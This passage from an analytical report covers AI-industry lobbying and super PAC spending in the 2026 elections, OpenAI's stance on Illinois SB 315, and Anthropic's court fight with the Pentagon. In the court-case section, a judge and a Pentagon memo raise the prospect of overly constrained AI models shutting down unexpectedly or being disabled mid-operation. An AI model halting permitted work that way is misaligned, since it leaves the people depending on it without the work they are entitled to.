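Kudon's first objection was reasonable in May 2026, though Wisor replied that specialist firms already evaluated AI models and that large accountants such as Deloitte and KPMG could also do audits. The law also gives the market for audits until 2028 to develop. Kudon's worry about start-ups is weaker, because a young company that adapts somebody else's model will rarely have the $500 million of revenue that would require it to be audited. It could still suffer indirectly if a large company published fewer open models.

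Several trade associations also objected to the audits. TechNet complained that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Anthropic, which supported the bill, had been a TechNet member. After the legislature passed the bill, the trade group NetChoice asked Governor JB Pritzker to veto it (Bos, 2026, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act VETO REQUEST*). CCIA made the same request three days later (*SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)*, 2026).

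Pritzker signed the bill anyway. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that the House had passed it unanimously and that only five senators had voted no. With those margins, it might well have passed without OpenAI's support. Still, NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) describes a fierce technology lobby against the law that did not include OpenAI or Anthropic. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, pointed to the two labs' support as proof that companies could comply.

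SB 315 therefore counts as a divergence between OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI got the result it wanted. Andreessen Horowitz was a partner of this small group from the start, which is stronger evidence of its position than membership of a large trade association would be, but weaker than a statement from the firm. The firm declined to comment when Transformer asked. No source reports that Andreessen Horowitz pressed OpenAI to change its stance.

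### How the network changed its message

Leading the Future now had two groups of backers that disagreed about state laws. On 28 May, after SB 315 passed, Build American AI said it supported the bill but warned that audits could become "politicized or ineffective" if agencies without enough AI expertise ran them. Audits were the main requirement in SB 315 that the California and New York laws lacked, so Build American AI was accepting what other states had already enacted while expressing reservations about the new requirement. Its position was somewhere between those of OpenAI and the American Innovators Network.

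Leading the Future also endorsed the RAISE Act, despite its campaign against the law's sponsor, Alex Bores. Six months earlier, the network had been running ads in support of a federal law that would have overridden state laws like it.

Transformer suggests that the network was trying to satisfy both OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz. The timing fits that explanation, since each endorsement came soon after OpenAI had moved in the same direction. But the network's strategists may also have acted because they could see that preemption was stuck in Congress, which is the reason Lehane gave for OpenAI's change. No published message or instruction shows which explanation is right.

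Leading the Future's election spending changed much less than its statements. In October, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that the network was still campaigning against candidates who wanted stricter AI rules or a halt to new data centres. Spending is the better guide to what the network wanted, because endorsing a bill that has already passed requires no sacrifice, whereas a legislator who won through the network's advertising may vote on AI bills for years.

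The network's methods also caused trouble. Within days of Build American AI's statement on SB 315, OpenAI called on AI advocacy groups to be honest about whom they represent and to avoid astroturfing, or faking grassroots support. Days later, Build American AI admitted that an outside contractor had been running anonymous X accounts exposed by the watchdog group the Midas Project and the journalist Taylor Lorenz. Lorenz had earlier found that a campaign linked to the network was paying influencers to spread anti-China messages.

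In October, The Intercept reported that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

### Staff complaints and the missing $25 million

Employees had been complaining about OpenAI's ties to the network since February 2026. That month, Leading the Future told the New York Times that the Brockmans' second $25 million would arrive by the end of March, but it did not.

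At a meeting in May that one employee described to Transformer as tense, staff pressed Lehane to clarify how OpenAI was connected to the super PAC. In an interview that month, Brockman said he did not agree with all of the network's spending decisions. On 28 May he publicly denied that OpenAI was funding it.

OpenAI published its own statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), on 1 June. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, showed employees a preview first. OpenAI wrote that it had never donated to a super PAC, that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI", and that it did not direct Leading the Future "or have visibility into their operations". It did not mention that Lehane had helped to set the network up. The sentence about directing the network was in the present tense,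 so it could be accurate and still mislead readers about how the network began.

Some employees welcomed the statement. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he disliked much of what he had heard about the network and was happy that OpenAI had published the statement. Another researcher, Shantanu Jain, was pleased to have something to show congressional staff.

On 11 June Brockman told employees on Slack he felt terrible that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become such a distraction for them. He wrote that he and his wife had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time".

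Brockman did not publicly announce that the second donation was not coming. The New York Times obtained his message and reported the news on 30 September. In July, as Stan notes, some OpenAI staff had pledged more than $200,000 in total to the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that competes with Leading the Future.

### Whether the staff forced him

Lovely credits the employees in the headline. The Guardrails Alliance said that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had caused the reversal, but as a rival group, it has a reason to want credit. Brockman's message to his staff is better evidence. A few weeks earlier, he had told an interviewer that he disagreed with the network's spending. In the passages of the message that the Times published, he wrote about the effect on the company and its employees instead of repeating this.

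The missed deadline complicates this, because the payment was already more than a month late when staff confronted Lehane in May. Brockman may have had his own doubts in March, may have been reacting to the first complaints in February, or may just have been slow to pay. The employees' gifts to the Guardrails Alliance came after his message, so they did not influence his decision.

Staff pressure and private doubts can also reinforce each other. A donor who is already unhappy with how a group spends his money is easier to persuade to stop giving, and regular complaints from colleagues give him more reason to examine the spending. Most likely, employees made the donation difficult for Brockman inside OpenAI, and his own misgivings made it easier to give in. He kept the decision within the company, which fits this account because it let him reassure his staff without publicly embarrassing the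 network he had helped to found. The words "at this time" also left him free to give again.

OpenAI's employees did this without board seats or supply contracts. A lab depends on employees whom rivals would like to hire, so its leaders have reason to listen when many of them object. Andreessen Horowitz owned shares in OpenAI and shared a political network with its president, but no source shows that it used either to keep him donating.

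### A president and his company on different sides

When the Brockmans gave their $25 million to Leading the Future in 2025, both OpenAI and the super PAC wanted federal rules in place of state ones. By May 2026, OpenAI was treating three state laws as the model for the country, while the Leading the Future network was spending money, some of it from OpenAI's president, to defeat the sponsor of one of those laws.

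OpenAI changed its policy after Brockman donated, so his donation alone does not show that he opposed the new policy. No one has reported that he argued against endorsing SB 315. Lehane's role was odder, since he had advised on creating a network that campaigned to override state AI laws, and then led OpenAI's effort to get more of them passed.

This makes it harder to say what OpenAI as a whole wanted in the first half of 2026. The company asked the public to judge it by "what we say and do publicly". By that test it supported SB 315, though it had supported SB 3444 only weeks before. Meanwhile Brockman, its president, was one of the largest donors to a network that still opposed many of the candidates most likely to write more bills like SB 315. His decision to stop giving did not change that, because the first $25 million already belonged to Leading the Future, and Vlasto and Moffatt decided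 how to spend it.

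## What the AI super PACs' money achieved in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future spent more to stop Alex Bores than it spent on any other candidate, and the rival Public First network spent even more to help him. Bores, a Democratic member of New York's state assembly, was running for Congress in the 12th district, in Manhattan. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) put the two networks' combined spending for and against him at $21.3 million, or 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all the year's primaries. He lost the primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another Democratic assembly member.

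### The RAISE Act and its author

Bores co-wrote the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025. That version would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have done in California. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law dropped the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and copied much of California's SB 53, including its requirements for safety plans and incident reports.

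Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in June 2025 that the original bill was too broad and might burden smaller companies. When Hochul signed the law, Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed it and repeated that they wanted a federal one.

Leading the Future opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for the stronger version of the law, according to a CNBC article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The network supported the amended law, so it was spending millions of dollars to punish him for provisions that never took effect.

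Adam Kovacevich, who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, thinks both networks' real audience was other politicians. In his reading, Leading the Future was warning legislators that it would target anyone who led a push for regulation without the industry's input, and Public First was promising to support anyone who did (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

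### Did the attacks help Bores?

Nathan Calvin of Encode, which favours AI regulation, thinks the campaign against Bores backfired. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash lifted him to "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat" (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). Bores said the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

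The attacks certainly made Bores better known, but Calvin leaves out the money spent supporting him. Rogelberg counts $19 million from all the super PACs that supported Bores, including some outside the Public First network, against $8 million from Leading the Future. Manhattan voters could have come to like Bores because of the supportive advertising, the publicity about the attacks, or both. These effects are hard to separate because Public First might have spent much less on Bores if nobody had been attacking him.

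Lasher was already the favourite, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to support him. Counting that together with Leading the Future's $8 million, about as much money was spent against Bores as for him. Lasher won with 39% of the vote. The race was close enough that the attacks might have lost Bores the seat even if they also raised his profile. Finding out would take polling from just before and after the advertisements ran.

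Leading the Future gained little on policy from the result. Lasher, the winner, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on new data centres. On election night he told the two big AI companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you". Leading the Future's Josh Vlasto did not celebrate Bores's defeat and said only that the group would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework. Calvin took this as a sign that the network knew it had not caused the defeat. But the network had little reason to celebrate either way, because Lasher had also sponsored the RAISE Act.

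### Who paid for Public First

The Public First network has the same structure as its rival. Public First Action, the 501(c)(4), is tied to one super PAC for Democrats, one for Republicans and one that supports both. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy, according to WYSU (2026). It gave another $20 million in July, citing the risks of increasingly powerful models, including its own Mythos. Axios reported that neither gift may be used to influence the election of any candidate.

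Most journalists had assumed that Anthropic's February gift to Public First would pay for campaign advertising, but the money could not be used to influence elections. Anthropic disclosed this restriction only when a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. The misunderstanding had helped Public First by making it look like a match for Leading the Future. Transformer concluded that Public First might be a "paper tiger", because it had spent only $3.48 million on elections by then. Public First then spent roughly $13 million to $15 million on Bores alone.

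Some of that money came from people at the labs. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that the bipartisan super PAC raised $3.4 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to its filings. Dario Amodei gave $1 million, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million. The super PAC passed nearly all of what it raised to its Democratic affiliate, which spent heavily on Bores, so some of Amodei's money probably reached that race.

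The same affiliate received nearly three times as much, almost $10 million, from Public First Action. If the group kept to the restriction, none of that money should have come from Anthropic, but the filings don't show whose it was.

The restriction limits Anthropic's influence on elections less than it appears to, because if Anthropic pays for policy advertising, Public First Action can use other donors' money for elections. The gifts may also have raised the amount the group could legally spend on candidates. Lawyers usually read the tax rules as requiring a 501(c)(4) to keep election work below half of its spending, so every dollar it spends on educating the public allows it to spend almost another dollar on election work.

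*Public First*, a page on technology writer Molly White's tracker Tech Influence Watch, describes the network as funded mainly by Anthropic. Anthropic may well be the largest donor, but its February gift was only a quarter of what Public First Action said it had raised by the end of June.

### What Leading the Future disclosed

Leading the Future's super PACs name their donors but reveal less about whom they pay. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, filed a complaint against the network's Democratic arm, Think Big, and its Republican arm, American Mission. Each had sent about 95% of its spending to a single new company. The two companies were registered in Delaware on the same day, 30 October 2025, gave mail centres in Nevada as their addresses, and had no websites. Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026) argues that they are shells that pass money to the real contractors,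 and that the law requires the super PACs to name those contractors.

The sums grew from $10.5 million in May to more than $30 million by late October, according to The Intercept's analysis, which Bot Mutiny summarises. A lawyer at the watchdog suggested that some contractors might not want the public to know they work for the network. Leading the Future says its methods are legal. The Federal Election Commission could decide whether they are, but it has too few members to act on complaints.

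The complaint is about hidden payees, not hidden donors, but the network's fundraising claims are also hard to check. Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)). Tech Influence Watch finds $80.8 million in the super PACs' filings for the whole election cycle. Undisclosed gifts to Build American AI and the Brockmans' unpaid second $25 million may each account for much of the gap.

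In its complaint, the Campaign Legal Center puts total disclosed gifts at about $125 million. That includes $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz and another $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The tracker records $50 million from all three combined, so the Center probably counted the same gifts twice.

### The November results

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, according to White's tracker, cited in Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Most of that money went to primaries. By late October, the two main networks had spent only $8.5 million on the general election, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026).

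These totals leave out spending by the 501(c)(4)s and spending on state elections. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported in August that more than $20 million of AI money, mostly from Meta and Google, had gone to state races. Google part-owns Anthropic, but this total isn't evidence of a divergence between them because it does not show whether Google backed candidates whom Anthropic's allies opposed.

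The best-known summary of the results, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), covers the two industries together. It reported on the morning after the election that crypto and AI companies had spent $250 million and that their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then. The losing campaigns had received $74.7 million of the two industries' money.

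About $170 million of the $250 million came from crypto. One race accounts for most of the $74.7 million, since crypto groups spent more than $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio from returning to the Senate. White lists no AI money in Ohio, nor in two of the other races, in Texas and Wisconsin. The AI groups' share of the losing money comes to about $7 million. The remaining nine races were these:

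| Race | What the AI groups spent, by White's count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins | Collins lost |
| Iowa, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $171,000 for Ashley Hinson | Hinson lost |
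| Kansas, Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall, including an advertisement by Alliance for a Better Future | Marshall lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques, in his primary | Marques lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, in her primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
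| Colorado, 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans. You Can Push Back: $977,000 for Manny Rutinel, in his primary | Rutinel beat Evans |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts, in his primary | Ricketts won |

Leading the Future's side lost both of its races here, and Public First's side won two of its three. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group outside the two networks, lost all four of its races. These are too few races to rank the groups, and much of the money had a different purpose. For instance, Public First spent money to make Marques the Republican nominee, and he won the nomination.

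The industry spent more in South Carolina than on any other competitive general election race. Graham was a sitting Republican senator, and her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Stan puts Leading the Future's spending on Graham at $4.8 million. The tracker later showed $5.2 million, probably because reports of late spending were still arriving. Before the vote, Rouhandeh (2026) argued in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* that Graham was not an outstanding champion of AI, and that the industry was desperate to keep the allies it had.

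Graham lost on a night when Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) said they might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. Leading the Future had spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.6 million supporting Democrats, so a Democratic landslide was bound to hurt its record.

AI may have contributed to the landslide. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures that day, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats in important races. But Hashim thinks that AI decided few people's votes outside certain local contests. Earlier polling by Blue Rose Research supports him. It found that AI had risen in importance to voters more than any other issue, but still ranked 29th out of 39.

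Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". That describes Leading the Future's results that night fairly well, but it omits Public First's own setback, since the group had spent more on Bores than on any other candidate.

Leading the Future claimed several successes in the early primaries, according to Fox News, including Buckhout in North Carolina, Melissa Bean in Illinois and four Texas Republicans who won or reached a runoff. Buckhout lost in November. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

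### Why win rates mislead

Fairshake, the crypto super PAC on which Leading the Future modelled itself, told a newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that most of these wins came in races with a clear or likely favourite, where Fairshake's candidates won 74 out of 74. In competitive races they won 10 out of 18. A super PAC can therefore raise its win rate as high as it likes by spending small amounts on candidates who are certain to win.

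AI groups relied on safe seats even more heavily in the general election. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending over the whole cycle went to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent $1.1 million supporting Ritchie Torres, a Democrat in a safe New York seat, who won.

The measured results also depend on which races count as competitive. White's tracker counts a race as competitive if the Cook Political Report, which forecasts elections, rated it a toss-up or leaning to one party. Tech Influence Watch's *Elections* uses ratings from 20 October for the Senate and 23 October for the House, and does not update them. *Elections* counts a race as a success for a group if the candidate it supported won or the one it opposed lost. Leading the Future's campaign against Bores therefore counts as a success, although the winner had co-sponsored the law that made Bores a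 target.

Measuring the money's effect requires a comparison with similar races in which AI groups spent nothing. Even an accurate count of wins is not enough, because super PACs choose their races. A group that backs favourites will win often even if its advertising persuades nobody, while one that helps allies in trouble may lose despite effective advertising. Graham, for example, might have lost by more without Leading the Future's support.

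The tracker allows a crude comparison. Mike Lawler of New York and Zach Nunn of Iowa, House Republicans in competitive seats, lost without any spending by AI super PACs. So did Ken Paxton, the party's Senate candidate in Texas. Republicans lost close races with and without AI money, so Graham's defeat is weak evidence that the money hurt her. But three hand-picked races in different states can't show that it made no difference.

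One poll suggests that AI money can harm a candidate. About three-quarters of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew had received help from an AI super PAC. Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns against Leading the Future, commissioned the survey. The result also depends on voters knowing about the help, but most AI-funded advertisements don't mention AI, and few viewers look up who paid for them.

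### What else the money can buy

A donation to a safe candidate may be worth making even though it can't change the result. Matt Sledge of The Intercept suggested that the goal may be to "buy themselves a few friends in Congress", since a handful of members can sometimes stop a bill. If that was the aim, a better test than the elections would be how the members Leading the Future supported vote on AI bills in 2027. Even those votes might not show that the money had any influence, because the members may have agreed with the network before it supported them.

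Money can also make legislators cautious. A state senator who saw a super PAC spend $8 million against Bores may leave liability or a release ban out of her bill without anyone knowing she considered either. Public First is trying to prevent this. Its co-founder Brad Carson promised in June that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards" (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)).

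The observable cases show little sign that the super PACs' money frightened legislators. The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously while Leading the Future was still campaigning against Bores. In Utah, Doug Fiefia won his race for the state Senate on the day Bores lost. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, and he had made the super PACs' money an issue in his campaign. But legislators who speak up are the least likely to have been frightened, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election, enough to pay for two more campaigns like the one against Bores.

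## Anthropic's investors in its dispute with the Pentagon

The conflicts over bills, chip exports and elections mostly took place in front of lawmakers and voters. In the February 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, the decision belonged to Anthropic's leaders rather than its investors. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, Anthropic refused to allow two uses, and the government threatened to blacklist the company. Some investors pushed for a settlement, and a few thought the refusal was wrong, but Anthropic kept both restrictions.

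### The two uses Anthropic refused

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explained on 26 February why he objected to two uses of AI. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) The first was mass surveillance of Americans. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and he feared that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The second was fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. He accepted that these might one day be vital to national defence, but said current models were too unreliable to control them.

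Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the military had it. The limits were terms in a contract that otherwise allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret security clearance while those terms were in force.

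In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new clause permitting "all lawful uses". *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that defence officials called the exceptions unnecessary because both uses were already illegal. This doesn't address Amodei's worry that the law still allowed too much surveillance. If the officials were right, the exceptions would hardly have restricted the Pentagon.

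The Pentagon had a better argument about control. A military that relies on Claude does not want to find out during an operation that its supplier objects. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei on 24 February that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department.

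At that meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called the threats contradictory, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. He refused the day before the deadline.

### What the designation means for customers

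On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to run its payroll. Amazon and Microsoft, which both supply the Pentagon, would have had to stop selling Anthropic computing power.

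The formal designation, which Hegseth signed on 3 March, was much narrower. It rested on two laws. One lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier or subcontractor from work on national security systems. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which Tannenbaum's *DoW and Anthropic Showdown Continues* describes as broader. Amodei (2026) told customers in a second statement, *Where things stand with the Department of War*, that the designation covered only their use of Claude on Pentagon contracts.

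The Pentagon had never before labeled an American company a supply chain risk, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). It gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude. Contractors got no transition period, and Microsoft complained about this in a court filing, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Backs Anthropic in Court Battle Against Pentagon's National Security Label*.

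### The money at stake

The contract was small relative to Anthropic's revenue. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic up to $200 million over two years. *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026) cites a Bloomberg estimate that this was about 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. That may be too high, because spread over two years the contract was worth at most $100 million a year, or about half a percent of Anthropic's annual revenue rate of $19 billion by early March.

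Losing other customers could have cost Anthropic far more. Businesses supplied about 80% of its revenue, and the planned share sale depended on that revenue continuing to grow. Anthropic's finance chief estimated that the designation might reduce 2026 revenue by hundreds of millions to multiple billions of dollars, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns, and investors raised similar ones. Even a bank with no military contracts might have left if it feared angering the administration. Anthropic had a reason to stress the harm, but the government offered the district court no evidence against the estimate.

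### What the investors did

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed Anthropic with Hegseth at a meeting and declined to take Anthropic's side, according to two unnamed people briefed on the conversation. Amazon would not comment to Albergotti. Jassy also discussed the dispute with Amodei, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026). Neither report says what Jassy asked for, or that he supported the Pentagon's demand. Amazon's reported conduct does not amount to a divergence, because Jassy could decline to defend Anthropic without opposing it.

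The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives. One unnamed source said the firms were also discussing possible solutions with other investors. Two sources told Reuters that some investors were contacting people they knew in the Trump administration. The investors mainly wanted to prevent a ban covering all Pentagon contractors. Seven people said the investors supported Anthropic but wanted it to find a solution. The Reuters article mentions no investor who asked Amodei to give up either restriction, and it does not report what Google, another of the largest shareholders, did.

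The investors' public silence is poor evidence of what they thought. One anonymous investor told Albergotti that speaking up might make matters worse, and another said Anthropic had asked them to say nothing.

Microsoft gave Anthropic the clearest support of any large investor, and did so under its own name. On 10 March, Microsoft (2026) filed a brief backing Anthropic's request for a court order against the designation. It warned that using such a label in a contract dispute could bring "severe economic effects", as quoted in Newser's *Microsoft Backs Anthropic in Court Fight Against Pentagon*. Microsoft also had its own business to protect, because it builds Claude into products it sells to the military. Without a pause in the designation, it would have had to "act immediately to alter existing product and contract configurations", according to MLex's *Microsoft backs Anthropic bid for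 restraining order against supply chain risk designation* (2026).

Trade groups also helped Anthropic. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI, wrote to Hegseth on 4 March to express concern. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a later brief for Anthropic from the council and three other technology associations. Amazon could therefore belong to a group that objected to the designation while its chief executive avoided objecting personally. The groups also had a wider reason to act, because the government could use the same power against any of their members.

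### Investors who thought the stand was mistaken

Mathews interviewed six people who had invested in Anthropic and found them split. Jacques Tohme of the firm Amerocap said he "did not agree" with the company's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected Anthropic's views on surveillance and weapons, but argued America's adversaries were pursuing these capabilities "with far fewer constraints". He was also disappointed that the two sides were airing a national security matter in public.

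Russell expected little harm from losing what was "really just one contract", so his objection was not mainly about money. His argument is reasonable for weapons, because if a rival army fields autonomous weapons that work, refusing to build them could lead to deaths. But Amodei claimed that Claude did not yet work well enough, and a rival's progress would not make it more reliable. Amodei had also offered to help the Pentagon with research on reliability and with a move to another supplier. Russell's argument is weaker for surveillance of Americans, which does little to match a foreign army.

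Other investors mainly disliked how Amodei had handled the dispute. Some told Reuters that he had antagonised Pentagon officials when he should have cultivated them, and one person briefed on the matter called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, which Sam Altman said also prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If so, a more tactful company might have got the same terms without a dispute.

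In a memo to staff that leaked on 4 March, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". Whether he was right depends on the wording of OpenAI's contract and who enforces it.

An email that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, gives the investors' complaint some support. After reading Anthropic's latest draft, he wrote, "I think we are very close here." A deal was apparently still possible, so better diplomacy might have produced one sooner. But the email also suggests that the Pentagon did not really regard Anthropic as a threat. If so, it may have wanted to punish the company before signing a deal.

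On 5 March Amodei apologised for the memo's tone and stressed how much Anthropic and the Pentagon had in common. This was a move in the direction the frustrated investors wanted, though the leak alone was reason enough to apologise. But he kept both restrictions and announced that Anthropic would sue.

Two of the investors Mathews quotes praised Amodei. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help Anthropic and said Amodei had done the right thing even if it did not. Alberto Emprin of 3LB Seed Capital called Amodei's argument "on the surface, unimpeachable". None of these four firms is known as a large shareholder. Anthropic had roughly 270 investors, and some of the people Mathews spoke to held their shares through investment vehicles, so the interviews show that opinions differed but not how much money was on each side.

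### The two court cases

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because each of the two laws sends challenges to a different one.

| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | Federal appeals court, three judges |
| Designation under challenge | The narrower one | The one under the 2018 act |
| Early order | Blocked the government's measures on 26 March | Refused on 8 April to suspend the designation |
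| Ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August | For the government, 2–1, 25 September |
| Main finding | The government retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism | The Pentagon had good grounds to see a security risk |

The judges disagreed about what makes a supplier a risk. The law in Lin's case defines the risk as an adversary sabotaging or subverting a system. The government's justification was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war. By August, government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. They instead cited a lack of trust, pointing to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin held that the Constitution does not let the government punish a company for criticising it.

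The appeals court's majority was more worried about Claude itself. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas called the model "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. His September opinion raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On this view, the Pentagon need not show that Anthropic means harm. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

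The September ruling supports limits on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. Lin's ruling blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. The Pentagon can therefore still refuse to buy Claude, but a contractor that makes boots can use it for payroll.

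On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not yet decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

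### Why Anthropic's leaders held out

The stand was popular with the public. Within days, Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's store, and Anthropic reported a record number of new users. But Amodei had refused before this happened, so it can't explain his decision. The popularity also brought in little money at first, since most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. The company's annual revenue rate rose from $14 billion to $19 billion in a few weeks, but that figure was reported six days after the refusal, so most of the growth probably came earlier.

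Divisions among the investors don't explain much. The documented disagreement was among small shareholders. The larger investors in the Reuters account mostly agreed that they wanted to avoid a blacklisting, and none is known to have demanded that Anthropic accept the Pentagon's clause. Amodei's conflict was far more with the government than with his investors.

Anthropic's governance structure would have protected Amodei if investors had pushed harder. Amazon's and Google's shares carry no votes, and a trust with no financial stake in the company can elect most of Anthropic's board. Investors who cannot remove a chief executive have less reason to threaten him. But no one has reported that an investor tried to overrule Amodei, or that the trustees or the board had to defend him. Shareholders in an ordinary company would also have struggled to replace its chief executive in the three days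 before Hegseth's deadline.

The most likely explanation is that Amodei and his colleagues believed what they said and that their employees expected them to act on it. Amodei had argued publicly against both uses in January. Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Some investors told Reuters that he would alienate a core group of employees and customers if he were seen to give in. At OpenAI, too, staff objections seem to have influenced the company's leaders more than any investor did.

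Lin's first order also made it easier to hold out, because it blocked the broadest measures within a month, before most customers had to choose between Claude and the government. Anthropic says the designation has still cost it billions of dollars in business. But government lawyers argued in the summer that the company had not yet lost its federal contracts and that its valuation had risen, and in November it sold shares at a valuation of roughly $1 trillion. Investors who had feared for the share sale therefore had less reason to press Amodei as the year went on. They might have pressed much harder if the courts had let Hegseth's original order stand.

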